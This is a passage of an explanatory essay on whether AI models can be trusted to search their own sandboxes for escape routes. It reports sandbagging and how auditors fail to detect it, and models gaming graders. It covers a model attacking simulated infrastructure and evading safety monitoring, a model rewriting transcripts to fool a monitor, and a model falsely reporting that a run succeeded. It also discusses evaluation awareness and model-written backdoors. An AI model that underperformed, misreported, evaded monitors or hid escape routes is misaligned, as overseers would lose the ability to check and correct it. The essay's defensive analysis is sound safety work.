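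The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts helped little because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test did restore its full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the technique was much less reliable for identifying which models had been sandbagging. That weakness matters less in a containment test, where the lab mainly wants the most thorough search it can get.

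To use the technique, the lab would need a correct example, such as a recorded escape through a known flaw. It isn't clear how far training on one example would generalize. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tests where it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tests where it was, so an example of escaping a container might not help with attacks on a hypervisor. All their sandbagging models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, and a model that sandbags without having been trained to might be harder to correct than one trained to underperform unless given a password. Training the tester to escape is also obviously risky, so the lab should do it only on a copy that it will not use for anything else.

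Some tasks make underperformance harder. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers pushed them towards believing they were in a test. But in programming tasks, the models often stated an intention to underperform and then wrote correct code. This suggests asking for work that can be checked. A model that has to supply a test program and its output for each boundary has fewer ways to hide a poor search than one that writes a paragraph of conclusions.

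There appears to be no public case of a model hiding an escape route it had found. Anthropic can't rule out that Mythos Preview underperformed in its tests of secrecy, because Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for those tasks and the model could probably recognise them as tests. Anthropic also reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions of the model actively obscured what they were doing.

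### What a habit of cheating does to a tester

A model can give a false report on its containment without planning to escape. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards. Training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. A reward-seeking model would tend to report whatever it expected the lab to reward, and a lab eager to start an evaluation might well reward a report of no problems.

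An Anthropic experiment shows how far the habit of cheating can spread. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 exploitable training environments taken from real use. In each one, Anthropic's monitoring had caught a model cheating during a training run, or a quality review had found that a model could cheat. The Opus-class model became strongly motivated to get high scores, and attacked simulated infrastructure to get them. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

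Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, which is some reason to trust a production model's report more than one from a model trained on faulty environments.

But the experiment measured attacks and cheating, not whether a model reports honestly on its own sandbox. The simulations may have been easy to recognise, and "not to the same degree" could still mean some misbehaviour. Some production training environments have also been faulty. However, Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

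A lab can also avoid giving the model an incentive to misreport, most simply by keeping containment tests out of training so that their results don't change the model's weights. Rewarding reports that containment held would produce too many of them, and rewarding only escapes would encourage the model to keep trying to escape.

A model's answer can also depend on who it thinks will read it. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 after the incident with the malicious Python package, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that an outside observer would not see its answers. Anthropic's internal research model, by contrast, acknowledged its biased reasoning when asked. A lab should therefore ask about a search more than once and vary who the model thinks will read the reply.

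Models sometimes report unwelcome findings about their developers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal chats, documents and code and asked it to review a draft section of the August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and Mythos 5 began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. It found the section largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms. The review shows that a model can find real faults in its developer's account, but not that Mythos 5 reported every fault it noticed.

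### Tests unlike the real setting

A model can search honestly and well for ways out of its containment and still mislead the lab if the setup it searches differs from the real one. A copy of OpenAI's containers without the package store might have passed every test in June, because the store was the escape route. The safest course is to test the real configuration, with all its services, immediately before using it.

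A model's behaviour can also differ between tests and real settings. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview occurred during complex internal work, not in its evaluations. Anthropic's pre-release checks also failed to detect the misalignment behind the break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has now added one.

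Frontier models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 89% of the time. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

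*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model directly doesn't settle whether it recognised a test while it was working. Reading what the model wrote unprompted doesn't settle this either, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of those in which it did not. Yet suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct answer in a test might be to refuse, then did the unsafe task anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect on open-weight models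 and another in which recognising the test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

Mowshowitz thinks test awareness could undermine safety assessments more than Anthropic allows, especially if a model were dangerously misaligned. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The paper also describes a partial remedy, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which a lab has and most outside evaluators don't.

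A containment test avoids some of this problem because the lab openly tells the model to escape. The test can measure how well the model attacks the sandbox, but it can't show whether the model would try to escape without being asked.

### Planted flaws and human review

A lab can test how well a model searches for flaws in its sandbox by planting known flaws and counting how many the model reports. If the model misses most of them, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Even if it finds all ten planted flaws, its true success rate on such flaws could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)). People can only plant flaws they already understand, so this result is weak evidence that the model can find zero-days. A model that could tell which flaws were planted might also report those and withhold the rest. Because a planted flaw gives the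 model a real way out, the lab needs a second sandbox around the first.

Human reviewers can check a reported flaw much more reliably than a clean report. They can reproduce an escape, but the auditing game shows that they can be very bad at judging whether a model is holding back. They also can't read every transcript. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use sends its researchers about 50 recorded runs a week. At that rate, reading 1,000 failed escape attempts would take 20 weeks.

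| Check | What it could catch | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a reported flaw | False alarms | Yes, on open-source software |
| Training on one correct example | Deliberate underperformance | Yes, on models trained to underperform |
| Planted flaws | Poor or dishonest searches | Yes for code-searching agents and training monitors; none found for a lab's own sandbox |
| Another company's model as checker | Shared blind spots and loyalties | Only for honesty about transcripts |
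| Human review | False alarms, faulty repairs | Strong at confirming flaws; weak at spotting underperformance |
| Formally verified components | Code that breaks its specification | None found for a lab's own sandbox |

### What the model learns from the search

A model that searches its sandbox learns about it, and that knowledge would help with a real escape. An Anthropic experiment suggests how much difference such knowledge can make. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of reward hacking to make the training monitor less likely to flag them. With a single try, it never got a transcript below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. With up to 50 edits and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of the transcripts. Anthropic considers this an unrealistically hard test of the monitor, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But a containment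 test that showed the model why each attempt failed would create similar conditions.

A model normally loses what it learned in a run when the run ends, unless it can leave notes. Later models could still learn it if transcripts or reports of the search entered their training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a finding that training models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, without the models mentioning that they were being tested. Training on documents about a sandbox might similarly change how a later model behaves inside it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

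Anthropic's record suggests that keeping such material out of training is hard. The company left its monitoring system's specific weaknesses out of the public Risk Report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Yet Mythos 5's review of that report pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

Letting a model test its own containment probably adds only modest risk, because coding agents already read and write much of a lab's infrastructure code. Security engineers also generally assume that an attacker knows how a system is built, and try to keep only its keys secret. A sandbox that is safe only while the model doesn't know its layout is already too weak. However, the lab does have to closely guard information about flaws it hasn't yet fixed.

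### Repairs that the model writes

Letting the model repair what it finds adds another risk. Anthropic's February Risk Report considers how a model that writes critical code for powerful organisations could insert vulnerabilities on purpose or make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. The April update also lists backdoors (concealed ways into a system) that a model might write to help later misaligned models. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low in both documents.

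A faulty repair should be easier to catch than a false clean report, because others can read the change and attack it. Simple checks may still not be enough. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could subtly underperform in machine-learning research without being caught by a basic monitor, which was itself a model given only instructions. Asking the model whether the repair worked doesn't replace checking the system. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped an experiment's files and then reported that the run had succeeded.

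It seems sensible to have a person approve a model's repairs to a sandbox's boundary and a different model attack them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often model-written repairs to its sandboxes introduced new flaws, so it's hard to tell how much these checks would help.

Formal verification could reduce the need to trust the author of a repair. A formally verified component comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that its code meets a written specification. The proof is just as valid if a model wrote the code as if a person did. But it covers only what is in the specification, and someone still has to configure the component correctly. The proxy that let an outsider make Claude upload a user's documents worked as its designers intended, so it could have been formally verified and still leaked the documents.
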